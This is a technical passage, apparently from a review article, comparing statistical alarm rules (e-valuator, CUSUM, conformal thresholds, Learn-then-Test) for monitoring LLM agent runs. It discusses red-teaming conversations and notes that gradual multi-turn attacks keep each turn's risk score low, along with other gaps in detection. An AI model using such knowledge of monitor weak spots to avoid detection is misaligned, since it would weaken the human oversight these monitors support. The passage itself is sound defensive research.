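The formula's result also depends on how long the run lasts, because the classifier for step 12 learns only from runs that reached step 12, while the shares of successes and failures come from all runs. If 80% of failing runs and 40% of successful runs reach step 12, reaching it doubles the evidence of failure, whatever the scores are.

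Bayes' rule also implies that earlier scores add nothing if the monitor reads the entire run so far and gives the exact probability of failure. The evidence then depends only on the latest score, so a threshold on that score would make the same decisions as a threshold on the evidence. Earlier scores help only to the extent that the monitor falls short of this ideal. A monitor that reads just the three latest steps, like the one Liang and colleagues used, leaves more room for improvement than one that uses the whole run well.

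### When the ratio is only an estimate

Ville's inequality applies to the true ratio. An estimated ratio can grow on average even in successful runs, and then a threshold of 1/α no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α.

In the two-score example, suppose the operator estimates that successful runs get a high score at 10% of their steps, but the true figure is 20%. A high score now multiplies the estimated evidence by 6 instead of 3, and a low score multiplies it by 0.44 instead of 0.5. In successful runs, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.44, or about 1.56, when it should be 1. An alarm set at 20 then goes off in 12% of successful runs within ten steps, more than twice the limit.

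Such errors also occur with real monitors. When Schirmer and colleagues used estimated ratios with a threshold of 1/α, false alarms exceeded both the 5% and 10% limits for the weaker of their two mathematics models. Sadhuka and colleagues tried a slightly less strict version of the same threshold on six datasets, and false alarms exceeded the limit on four. They attribute the excess to errors in the estimated ratio.

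The fourth stage of e-valuator solves this problem by using calibration runs to set the threshold. It applies the binomial rule from the previous section to the estimated evidence, as it would to any other score. The resulting threshold may be above or below 20. If the classifiers overestimate the evidence, they also do so on the calibration runs, which raises the threshold to compensate.

The limit on false alarms therefore follows from the same argument, under the same conditions, as the limit for a single threshold on raw scores. The theory of e-processes only gives a reason to expect more detections from this way of combining scores. A bad estimate leads to fewer detections, but the limit still holds.

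The classifiers use half of the calibration runs. Experiments have given mixed results on whether the evidence justifies giving up those runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues mention that one can get an exact e-process from estimated ratios by assuming that a run's scores are independent and identically distributed across steps. Scores from an agent's run rarely meet this assumption, since a mistake at step 5 usually affects step 6.

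### Why many failing runs end before the alarm

Even an exact e-process does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. The number of failures it catches depends on how fast evidence accumulates and how long runs last.

Statisticians measure the growth in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. Reaching an alarm threshold of 20 takes log 20, or about 3.0 nats. If evidence in failing runs grows by an average of 0.1 nats per step, multiplying by about 1.1 each time, the alarm takes about 30 steps. A failing run of ten steps accumulates only 1.0 nat on average, which corresponds to evidence of 2.7, and usually ends without an alarm. In the two-score example, evidence grows by 0.38 nats per step, so the alarm takes about eight steps.

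Some failing runs reach 20 sooner than average. If the log evidence from each step is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.1 nats in failing runs, the accumulated evidence reaches 20 within ten steps in roughly one failing run in ten.

False alarms are also far below the limit in this case. A score history that sets off an alarm at a threshold of 20 is at least 20 times as likely in failing runs as in successful ones, so the false-alarm rate is at most a twentieth of the detection rate. If the alarm catches 10% of failing runs, it wrongly flags at most 0.5% of successful ones, although the operator was willing to accept 5%.

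Calibrating the threshold on successful runs of similar length uses the rest of the false-alarm allowance. In the same model, a threshold of about 6 keeps false alarms to 5% over ten steps and catches roughly a third of failing runs, missing the rest. Checking twice as often wouldn't help unless the extra checks provided new information. To catch more failures, the operator needs a monitor that better separates failing runs from successful ones at each step, or has to accept more false alarms.

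### CUSUM alarms

Many runs start well and go wrong partway through. If an operator multiplies together a fixed ratio for each score, a long good start can push the evidence down to 0.01, and later scores must then raise it 2,000-fold to reach 20. The true ratio for whole histories is less prone to this because some failing runs also start well.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, handles late failures by never letting the total fall below zero:

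Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

Here zₜ is the suspicion score at step t, scaled so that typical successful steps score near zero, and k is a small allowance the operator subtracts at every step. With k = 0.5, scores of 0.2, 0.4, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.9 give totals of 0, 0, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.2. The total crosses an alarm threshold of 3 at step 5, even though the highest single score is only 1.9.

Because the total resets at zero, it has repeated chances to climb, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. On an endless stream of normal data, a CUSUM will normally raise a false alarm eventually. Engineers therefore judge it by the average number of checks before a false alarm. This average alone doesn't give the false-alarm rate for an agent's run, which also depends on the number of checks in the run. If the average is 200 checks and false alarms arrive at a constant rate, about 5% of successful runs with ten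 checks will set off the alarm, as will about 18% of those with forty.

For agents, researchers have instead set CUSUM thresholds from whole successful runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) does this with an echo-state network, a recurrent neural network whose internal connections stay random and fixed. Training fits only a final linear layer, which takes under two seconds. The network learns from successful runs to predict the next step's measurements, and its prediction error is the suspicion score. Dubey ran separate CUSUMs on the text of each step, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and data about its actions, such as tool errors and response times. The alarm threshold is a quantile of the highest totals in successful validation runs.

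Dubey compared this monitor with a simpler one that scored each step on its own, using 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures. Accumulating evidence helped more when more of the run remained after the failure began. The detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the simpler monitor's when three or fewer steps remained, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more.

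Few failures left that much time in another collection, AFTraj-2K, which contains recorded agent runs labelled by other researchers. Of its 771 failing runs, only 53 had nine or more steps left after the failure began, and 61% ended within three steps of that point. Dubey's monitor caught 51% of the failures with nine or more steps left and none of those with three or fewer. Overall, it caught 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

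*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies a CUSUM to an agent that operates a desktop computer. It adds up six signals at each step, including how unusual the screen looks and how often the agent writes phrases such as "going in circles". It sets the threshold by applying binomial tests to successful runs, which gives a guarantee that can fail 5% of the time because of an unlucky calibration set.

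With a limit of 10% false alarms, the alarm caught 42% of 71 failing runs, half of them at least 31 steps before the end. The measured false-alarm rate exceeded 10% in 4.5% of 200 repetitions with separate runs for training, calibration and testing, which is close to what the guarantee allows. The alarm caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, where runs were often long, but none of the five failures in the document editor and media player. Most missed runs again ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident claim of success.

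Kumar and colleagues also tested a martingale alarm on the same data. It turned each step's scores into a conformal p-value, and the evidence for an alarm grew when these values were small. A valid bet could, for example, multiply the evidence by 1/(2√p), which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.5 for a p-value of 1. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the measured rate was 9.7%. The martingale alarm went off earlier than the CUSUM but caught fewer failures.

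This method doesn't require estimating how failing runs behave, but it does require a strong condition. In a successful run, each p-value must be no more likely to be small than a uniform random number, even given the run's earlier p-values. Calibration on other runs doesn't guarantee this, because an unusual but successful run can produce many small p-values in a row.

### Watching several signals at once

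Operators may want separate alarms for repeated actions, tool errors and unusual text. If they respond whenever any alarm goes off, false alarms add up across signals as they do across repeated checks.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) shows how poorly this can work with little calibration data. Wang monitored the further training of a small language model, not agent runs, and tracked five statistics of the model's internal activations. Each statistic had two CUSUMs, one for increases and one for decreases. Limiting the combined false-alarm rate to 5% without assuming independence means limiting each of the ten CUSUMs to 0.5%.

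Wang had only two healthy training runs for each calibration, so the observed false-alarm rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to confirm a rate of 0.5%. In all three rotations of the data, the combined alarm went off on the held-out healthy run. In a simulation with twelve independent signals, Wang set each threshold high enough to avoid false alarms in two calibration series. On new data, the individual false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 58%, and the combined rate was 98.5%.

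Setting strict limits for separate alarms requires many more calibration runs, as it does for separate checks. Combining the signals before calibration avoids this. Dubey takes the largest of the three CUSUM totals at each step, and Kumar and colleagues add their six signals together. Either way, each run has one highest value, and a single threshold on it controls false alarms for all the signals together.

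However, an added signal that is noisy and only weakly predicts failure will sometimes produce the highest value in a successful run. This raises the threshold, so the useful signals detect fewer failing runs.

With exact e-processes, the operator can average the evidence from several signals and keep the threshold at 20, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. If only one of five signals reacts to a failure, its evidence has to reach about 100 to bring the average to 20. That takes 1.6 nats more than reaching 20 would, or 16 more steps at 0.1 nats per step.

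## Whether accumulated evidence beats a single threshold

Sadhuka et al. and Schirmer et al. both tested whether e-valuator makes up for the calibration runs it uses to train its classifiers, and their results suggest different answers.

### Results in favour of accumulating evidence

Sadhuka and colleagues used three agents and six sets of mathematics and question-answering problems. Two of the agents called tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 judged the run after each call. The third agent was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, with a process reward model as the monitor. The team calibrated each method on a random 20% of the runs, tested it on the rest and repeated this 50 times.

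The largest gap they describe is on HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from several documents. With a 40% limit on false alarms, four rules gave these results:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, alarm below a 40% chance of success | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated evidence, threshold of 1/α, randomly lowered at the last step | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated evidence, threshold from calibration runs (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
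| Raw score, threshold from calibration runs | 12% | 36% |

Only the last two rules stayed within the limit, and e-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the calibrated threshold on raw scores. A 40% limit is much looser than most operators would accept, though, because a rule can meet it while discarding 31% of the agent's successful runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested stopping the run at each alarm on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, or 86% of the original, and the agent used 84% of the tokens. The rules based on raw scores needed more than 98% of the tokens to keep a similar accuracy.

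### Results in favour of a single threshold

Schirmer and colleagues also used MATH, with solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B. A newer process reward model scored each step. They added two collections of harmful outputs. In Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, people try to get a model to say something harmful, and the safety classifier Llama Guard scored the conversation after each turn. FineHarm contains single responses, and a small model fine-tuned on FineHarm scored them token by token.

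*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of these experiments from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate results for a 20% limit on false alarms, with the threshold set by conformal risk control.

| Runs | Detection, threshold | Detection, e-valuator | Share of run before alarm, threshold | Share of run before alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
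| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-teaming conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The methods detected almost the same share of failures in three of the four cases, but e-valuator detected far more on the red-teaming conversations. The version of e-valuator with a fixed threshold of 1/α detected the most failures on MATH at strict limits, but it exceeded those limits for Mistral-7B.

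### Two measures of how early an alarm comes

The two groups also measured detection speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues take the failing runs that a method detects and average the share of each run that had passed before the alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average run length over failing runs, which presumably counts an undetected run at its full length, since nothing stops it.

These measures can rank two methods in opposite orders. Suppose ten failing runs have ten steps each. A threshold catches three of them, all at step 2. An evidence rule catches the same three at step 2 and five more at step 7.

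| | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs detected | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average share of the run before the alarm, detected runs only | 20% | 51% |
| Average steps before the alarm or the end, all failing runs | 7.6 | 6.1 |

The evidence rule is never later than the threshold on any run. It looks much slower when only detected runs are counted because its average includes five difficult runs that the threshold missed.

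In the red-teaming result, about 76% of a harmful conversation takes place on average before the alarm or the end, for both the threshold and e-valuator, if undetected conversations count at their full length. The threshold looks much faster when only flagged conversations count, because it raised its alarms after 26% of the conversation and e-valuator after 55%.

On MATH, the threshold still does better on this second measure, at 48% against the other method's 52% with Mistral-7B, and 55% against 61% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both methods detected nearly the same number of failures there, so the threshold's earlier alarms are probably not due only to which runs it caught.

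Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite on MATH. With a 30% limit, failing runs lasted 5.5 steps on average under e-valuator and at least 6.8 under every other method. On HotpotQA with a 40% limit, the averages were 3.2 steps for e-valuator and 4.3 for the calibrated threshold on raw scores. That threshold gave shorter failing runs only on AIME, a set of harder competition problems. The different measures therefore explain the red-teaming result, but not why the groups disagree about MATH.

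Undetected cases cause the same problem in statistical research on change detection. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (Miyagawa and Ebihara, 2026) shows that averaging over only the detected cases makes delays look too short. Miyagawa and Ebihara borrow a method from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. They treat a sequence that ends without an alarm as one whose alarm would have come later, at an unknown time.

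The method assumes that the length of a sequence doesn't depend on its content. That is doubtful for agents, which end a run when they signal that the task is finished. Also, an operator who wants to save computation needs to know how many steps the agent actually took, not when an alarm would have come in a longer run.

### How much of the false-alarm limit each method uses

On HotpotQA, the calibrated threshold on raw scores had a false alarm rate of only 12%, well below the 40% limit. The binomial rule that Sadhuka and colleagues used is cautious in case the calibration set is unlucky, but that caution can't explain such a low rate. With 100 successful calibration runs and no tied scores, the rule would give an average of about 28%.

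Tied scores are probably the cause, because the monitor was a judge model that wrote its probability as text. E-valuator combines several scores, so its evidence takes many more distinct values and its threshold can get closer to the limit.

The results for the two raw-score rules give a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose an operator applied the looser cut-off to a random 40% of runs and the stricter one to the rest. False alarms would be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 12%, or about 31%, the same as for e-valuator. Detection would be 0.4 × 84% + 0.6 × 36%, or about 55%. So of the 42-point gap in detection between the stricter cut-off (36%) and e-valuator (78%), about 19 points come from using more of the false-alarm limit and about 23 from making better use of the scores.

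Ties matter much less in the experiments of Schirmer and colleagues, because the process reward models and Llama Guard produce probabilities with many decimal places. The raw-score threshold also had an advantage there, because it had only the average guarantee, while e-valuator had to meet the stricter high-probability one. When Schirmer and colleagues gave the threshold a high-probability guarantee too, it detected about as many failures on MATH as e-valuator did.

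Neither group tested accumulated evidence with an average guarantee. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*. They apply the rank argument to the highest value that the evidence reaches in each calibration sequence.

Ding and colleagues also estimate that lowering the threshold saves a number of steps roughly equal to the reduction in its logarithm divided by the rate at which evidence grows. Lowering it from 20 to 6 reduces the logarithm by 1.2 nats, which saves about 12 steps if evidence grows by 0.1 nats per step. But the new threshold is valid only for the maximum length used in calibration, whereas 1/α works for any length.

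The number of checks can also change which method performs better. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares e-values at a fixed threshold of 1/α with a standard early-stopping rule that is recalibrated for each schedule of checks. With five planned checks, the standard rule detected a real treatment effect 87% of the time and the e-values 69%. With a check after every pair of patients, the standard rule detected it 10% of the time and the e-values 75%. Results from agents that make a few tool calls may therefore not carry over to a monitor that scores every token.

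### What the earlier scores add

Using earlier scores should help less when the monitor is better, and the results of Schirmer and colleagues fit this. The FineHarm monitor was trained on the same kind of harm it was tested on, and both methods caught nearly all of it. Llama Guard had no special training for the red-teaming conversations, and using its earlier scores there raised detection from 32% to 54%.

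*SafeDream* (2026) gives a reason history might help in such conversations. When an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns, each turn's risk score is weak and noisy, but the scores rise as the attack proceeds. A rule that adds them up can detect this trend before any single score is high.

The type of failure matters as well. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, scored each step by how far the agent's internal activations were from those in successful runs. They compared several ways of turning the step scores into one score for the run. Using the highest step score was best, or tied for best, on only 3 of 13 datasets.

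On grade-school mathematics problems solved by a 32-billion-parameter model, averaging the three highest scores raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.85. On one set of customer-service runs, the same averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73, and averaging over all steps lowered it to 0.65. Naagarajan and Streif explain that a wrong calculation tends to disturb several steps slightly, while a customer-service agent often fails at the single step where it gives up. These figures measure how well the scores rank finished runs, not how early an alarm would come.

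Dubey found that a monitor without memory did better than the accumulating monitor on two sets of short research tasks, with AUROCs of 0.85 against 0.78 on one and 0.67 against 0.56 on the other. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the two monitors also calculated their step scores differently and these datasets had the fewest successful runs to learn from.

Some of e-valuator's advantage may not come from accumulating evidence. On MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues found that many alarms came after the first step, when there is only one score. E-valuator interprets that score with a classifier trained specifically for step 1.

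If successful runs never score above 0.3 at step 1 but often reach 0.7 later, that classifier can treat a score of 0.5 at step 1 as a warning. A single threshold high enough to allow the later scores would miss it. Adjusting the raw scores for the step number might bring much of the same benefit.

The classifiers also use run length, which can be informative by itself. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs, the number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.72. The 23 points that remain on HotpotQA after matching false alarms could come from the score history, the step number, the run length or a combination.

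### How much data the classifiers need

Sadhuka and colleagues had 5,000 runs on MATH and used 1,000 of them for calibration. They trained the classifiers on 500 of those 1,000. At a success rate of 57%, about 285 of the 500 runs succeeded and 215 failed. When they cut the calibration set to 100 runs, the average detection rate changed little, but the rate varied more from one random split to the next.

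Other agents provide fewer failures to learn from. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks, 500 runs contain only about 50 failures, and the classifiers for late steps have even fewer to train on. Token-by-token monitoring makes the problem worse because a classifier at token 300 has 300 scores as inputs. That may be why Schirmer and colleagues found that single thresholds had the highest detection on FineHarm, although both methods were close to 100% at a 20% limit.

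Giving up half of the runs also makes the alarm threshold stricter. At α = δ = 5%, the binomial rule gives an average false-alarm rate of 2.5% with 200 successful runs and 2.0% with 100. Accumulated evidence improves on a single threshold only if it separates successful from failed runs well enough to make up for this difference.

### Choosing a method and testing the choice

A single threshold is the better starting point when the monitor reads the whole run and was trained to detect the kinds of failures the operator wants to catch. It also suits operators with few recorded failures, and agents that tend to fail at one decisive step. Accumulated evidence is more promising when the monitor sees only part of the run or was built for another purpose, when problems build up over several steps, and when the operator has several hundred finished runs that include many successes and many failures.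 If the main problem is tied scores, breaking ties at random is an easier fix.

To find out where e-valuator's advantage comes from, researchers could compare five rules on the same runs and monitor scores:

- the highest raw score, with random tie-breaking;
- the highest raw score after adjusting for the step number;
- the number of steps alone;
- e-valuator with only the latest score as input to each classifier;
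- e-valuator with the full score history.

Every rule would get the same total number of calibration runs, including any it needs for training, and the same kind of guarantee at a 5% limit. The researchers would repeat the comparison with 100, 500 and 2,000 calibration runs, and with monitors that read either the whole run or only the latest steps. They would report the detection rate, the average number of steps over all failing runs and, for each pair of rules, the delay on runs that both detect.

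The last two rules both use the step number and the run length, so comparing them would measure the value of earlier scores. If two rules disagree on 20% of failing runs, a test with 500 failing runs measures the difference in their detection rates with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one on the red-teaming conversations, and to show whether the rules that nearly tied on MATH differ by more than a few points.

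## What can be promised about missed failures

A rule that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms, so such a limit doesn't guarantee that any failures are caught. Flagging 5% of runs at random catches 5% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate. How much better a rule can do depends on how differently the monitor scores failing and successful runs.

### The most any alarm rule can detect

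Total variation distance measures this difference. Any set of possible score histories contains some share of the failing runs' histories and some share of the successful runs' histories. The distance is the largest gap between these two shares across all sets. It is 0 if failing and successful runs produce the same histories equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same history.

Every alarm rule corresponds to one such set, the histories that set off the alarm at some step. The detection rate is the share of failing runs in the set, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in it. The gap between them can't exceed the total variation distance, so a rule with a false-alarm rate of at most α satisfies

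detection rate ≤ α + total variation distance.

This limit applies to any rule that works from the same scores, including a threshold on raw scores or on accumulated evidence. It also applies to rules that use random numbers, because they are averages of rules that don't. Calibration sets the threshold but can't increase the distance. If the distance is zero, no test can do better than random guessing, as Sadhuka and colleagues point out.

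In the two-score example, successful runs get a high score at 20% of their steps and failing runs at 60%. After one step the distance is 0.4, so no rule with 5% false alarms can catch more than 45% of failures. The best such rule flags a random quarter of the high scores and catches only 15%. After ten steps the distance is 0.82, so the limit is 87%, and the best rule catches 86%.

The share of failures caught minus the false alarm rate gives a minimum for the total variation distance between the score distributions of failed and successful runs. On HotpotQA, e-valuator caught 78% of failures with a 31% false alarm rate, so the distance was at least about 0.47, apart from sampling error. If it was no larger than 0.47, no rule using those scores could catch more than 52% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate.

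### Calibrating on failing runs

An operator who needs a guarantee about missed failures can calibrate on failing runs instead. The operator takes the highest score that each failing run reached and sets the threshold so that few of these scores fall below it. With 99 failing runs and an allowed missed-failure rate β of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores. By the same rank argument as before, a new failing run stays below the threshold, and is missed, with probability 5%. If scores can tie, the guarantee holds only if the alarm also goes off when a score equals the threshold.

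If checking an alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes and a missed failure could wipe a customer database, the operator has more reason to limit misses than false alarms. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, make this argument for robots, where a single failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

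Robotics researchers have calibrated alarms this way for several years. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* describes warning systems that miss less than a chosen share ε of unsafe situations. The method needs as few as 1/ε data points, or 20 for a 5% limit, close to the 19 required by the rank argument.

With fewer failing runs than that, the only rule that meets the guarantee on missed failures is to flag every run, whereas the fallback under a false-alarm limit is to flag none.

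Failing runs are also harder to collect when an agent is good. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks needs about 990 runs to produce 99 failures, nine times as many as it needs to produce 99 successes. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses this shortage with a form of nearest-neighbour classification, which needs less data than most machine learning methods. It also calibrates the classifier without setting any data aside.

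The rank argument again limits only the average missed-failure rate over calibration sets. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), conformal failure predictors met their error limit on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it. The stricter binomial rule also works on failing runs, but it causes more false alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on the MATH problems, calibrating on incorrect solutions. The missed-failure rate stayed within its limit, but low limits led to more false alarms. This increase was larger for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for the weaker Mistral-7B.

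Schirmer and colleagues link this difference to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. That share can't explain it directly, because the false-alarm rate is calculated only over correct solutions and so doesn't depend directly on how many there are. A more likely reason is that a stronger model's mistakes look more like its correct work, so catching them requires a more sensitive threshold. Claude also produced fewer failures to calibrate on, which makes any correction for small samples more conservative.

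### What swapping the hypotheses would give

Schirmer and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no existing tool for monitoring language models, including e-valuator, guarantees a missed-failure rate. They add that sequential tests like e-valuator can control only false alarms. But Sadhuka and colleagues say in a footnote to the e-valuator paper that a user could control missed failures instead by swapping the two hypotheses and applying the same techniques.

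After the swap, the test starts from the assumption that the run will fail. It clears the run once the probability of the scores in successful runs, divided by their probability in failing runs, is high enough. If this ratio is exact, a threshold of 1/β ensures that at most a share β of failing runs is ever cleared. If the ratio is estimated, the operator can set the threshold from failing calibration runs.

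The operator then flags every run that the test hasn't cleared. The test might clear a run at any step, including the last, so the operator doesn't know whether to flag a run until it ends. This method is useful for choosing which finished runs a person should review, but it can't stop a failing run early.

To get an early alarm, the operator can keep e-valuator's original evidence of failure and use the binomial rule to choose a threshold that nearly all failing runs cross.

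The e-valuator framework can therefore support a limit on misses, so Schirmer and colleagues overstate the limitation when they say that such tests can control only false alarms. Their appendix does add to the footnote by developing and testing the method for an early alarm. Either way, the operator gives up the limit on false alarms to get one on misses.

### Warnings that come too late

In a missed-failure rate, a failure counts as caught even if the alarm goes off at the last step, after the agent has deleted the wrong files. Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) add a time requirement in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*. Their wrapper for already trained agents issues warnings a chosen number of steps before a failure. They prove that the rate of failures without a timely warning stays below any limit the user sets, provided that calibration runs and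 new runs are exchangeable.

The wrapper could meet this limit by warning constantly, so Katz and colleagues also trained it to avoid false alarms. In small problems where they could calculate the lowest possible false-alarm rate, the wrapper's rate came close to it. They also tested it in simulations of a walking humanoid robot and of a quadcopter avoiding obstacles.

An operator calibrating a threshold can include the same requirement by counting a failing run as missed unless the alarm goes off by the deadline. Lowering the threshold never delays an alarm, so conformal risk control still works. But some limits on missed failures can't be met even by flagging every run. Suppose the operator requires three steps' notice, the monitor gives its first score after step 1, and 8% of failures happen within the first three steps. No threshold can flag those failures early enough, so a 5% limit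 can't be met.

### Limiting both errors at once

A limit on false alarms sets a minimum for the threshold, and a limit on misses sets a maximum. Suppose 5% of successful runs ever score above 0.70, and 20% of failing runs never reach 0.55. Keeping false alarms to 5% then requires a threshold of at least 0.70, while keeping misses to 20% requires one of at most 0.55, so no threshold meets both limits. More calibration runs would locate these two values more precisely but wouldn't remove the gap between them.

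The total variation limit applies to every alarm rule. To keep the false alarm rate to α and the miss rate to β, a monitor needs a total variation distance of at least 1 − α − β between the distributions of its score histories on failing and successful runs. For 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the distance must be at least 0.75. An operator whose monitor falls short has to accept a higher rate of false alarms or misses, or find a better monitor.

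The operator can also use both thresholds, stopping runs that score above 0.70 and sending runs that peak between 0.55 and 0.70 to a reviewer. This stops at most 5% of successful runs and lets at most 20% of failing runs through unreviewed. The reviewer may spend a lot of time on successful runs, because nothing limits how many of them fall in the middle band.

Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and others, checks whether the calibration data support the limits on both false alarms and missed failures. The operator lists candidate thresholds in advance. For each candidate, the method tests the hypothesis that the threshold breaks at least one limit, and it accepts the threshold only if the data reject this hypothesis.

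Suppose the limits are 10% false alarms and 20% missed failures, and the operator has 100 successful and 100 failing calibration runs. At one candidate threshold, the alarm goes off on 3 successful runs and misses 10 failing ones. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, the chance of three or fewer false alarms would be 0.8%. If the true missed-failure rate were 20%, the chance of ten or fewer misses would be 0.6%.

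The p-value for this candidate is the larger of the two, 0.8%. The method doesn't add the two probabilities because a threshold that breaks a limit can pass only if the test of that limit wrongly passes it. The method must still correct for the number of candidates. With ten candidates and an allowed 10% chance of an unlucky calibration set, the simplest correction requires each candidate's p-value to be at most 1%, so this one passes. A candidate with five false alarms would fail, because five or fewer would occur with probability 5.8% at a true rate of 10%.

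If several candidates pass, the operator can choose the one that detects the most failures. If none passes, the method returns no threshold.

Podolinsky and colleagues used Learn-then-Test on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their monitor is a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations. They counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came by the time the failure became apparent.

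The monitor was trained and calibrated 14 times on different splits of a simulated benchmark. With false-alarm limits between 15% and 50%, each paired with a detection target, Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 cases. When it returned one, the monitor met both the limit and the target on new attempts at tasks from the training set. A standard conformal threshold on the highest score was always available, but met its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of cases.

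This comparison makes the conformal threshold look worse than it is. Its guarantee covers the average over calibration sets, so we should expect individual sets to exceed the limit often. The comparison also counts only the cases Learn-then-Test accepted, where the monitor probably separated failures from successes well. With at most ten accepted cases for each limit, a perfect record can't show that the targets would hold 90% of the time, which is what the method promises here. The refusals may be more useful in practice, since the operator learns before deployment that the data don't support the requested limits.

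### Three ways to count missed failures

Researchers use similar words for three different quantities:

- P(no alarm | failure) is the missed-failure rate, the share of failing runs without an alarm.
- P(failure | no alarm) is the share of unflagged runs that fail.
- P(failure and no alarm) is the share of all runs that fail without an alarm.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, and the alarm has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 57% detection rate. The table gives the expected numbers if the agent fails on 10% of its runs and if it fails on 1%.

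| | 10% of runs fail | 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs flagged | 57 | 5.7 |
| Successful runs flagged | 45 | 49.5 |
| Failing runs missed | 43 | 4.3 |
| Successful runs not flagged | 855 | 940.5 |
| Share of failing runs missed | 43% | 43% |
| Share of unflagged runs that fail | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of all runs that fail unflagged | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 56% | 10% |

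The alarm is equally good in both columns, but the second agent's operator could advertise that 99.5% of unflagged runs succeed. Without any alarm, the figure would be 99%.

When failures are rare, the last two quantities in the list can be low even if the monitor is poor. Only the missed-failure rate stays the same when the share of failing runs changes, as long as the failures themselves remain similar. The other two are still useful in practice, because someone who has to rely on an unflagged result cares how often such results are wrong, and someone who pays for the damage cares how many undetected failures to expect per 1,000 runs.

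#### Limits on failures that go through unflagged

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) limits the joint probability P(failure and no alarm) for single actions instead of whole runs. It protects an agent that operates a mobile phone. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each action before the agent carries it out. Low-risk actions go ahead. For risky ones, a second model decides whether the agent should reconsider, abort or ask the user to confirm.

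The calibration limits harmful actions that go ahead as a share of all proposed actions. The share of autonomous actions that are harmful can exceed this limit, although Feng and colleagues describe a 1% limit as capping that share at 1%. If the Guardian lets through only 20% of proposed actions, and 1% of proposed actions are harmful and go ahead, then 5% of the actions it lets through are harmful. The risk also adds up over a run, so at 1% per proposed action, as many as 30% of runs with 30 actions could include a harmful action that goes ahead.

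CORA's results show how much such figures depend on the mix of tasks. Its harm rate was 4.4% on 150 tasks designed to involve harm. The rate fell to 2.2% when Feng and colleagues gave equal weight to 150 benign tasks, only because those tasks contributed no harmful actions.

*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also limits the joint probability that a result is wrong and is accepted. The system reads chest X-rays for 14 possible findings, such as pneumonia, and decides for each one whether to accept the automatic result or send it for further review. It uses a separate threshold for each finding to keep this probability to 5%.

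For infiltration, an abnormal patch in the lung, accepting every result would have given an error rate of 21.9%, and the router cut it to 3.5%. For cardiomegaly, edema, emphysema and hernia, accepting every result would have given error rates between 1.1% and 3.8%. The router left those rates unchanged, so it stayed within the limit but caught practically none of the errors in these four findings.

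#### Limits on failures among unflagged outputs

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, limits the error rate among outputs a system releases, which corresponds to P(failure | no alarm). The systems Kotte studied extract names from text, answer questions or fill in structured data, and can withhold an answer.

The share of failures among unflagged runs needs a different calibration method because it doesn't always rise as the alarm becomes less sensitive. It falls if the additional runs left unflagged are mostly successes. Kotte therefore starts with the most cautious threshold and tests less cautious ones in a fixed order, stopping at the first that fails the test.

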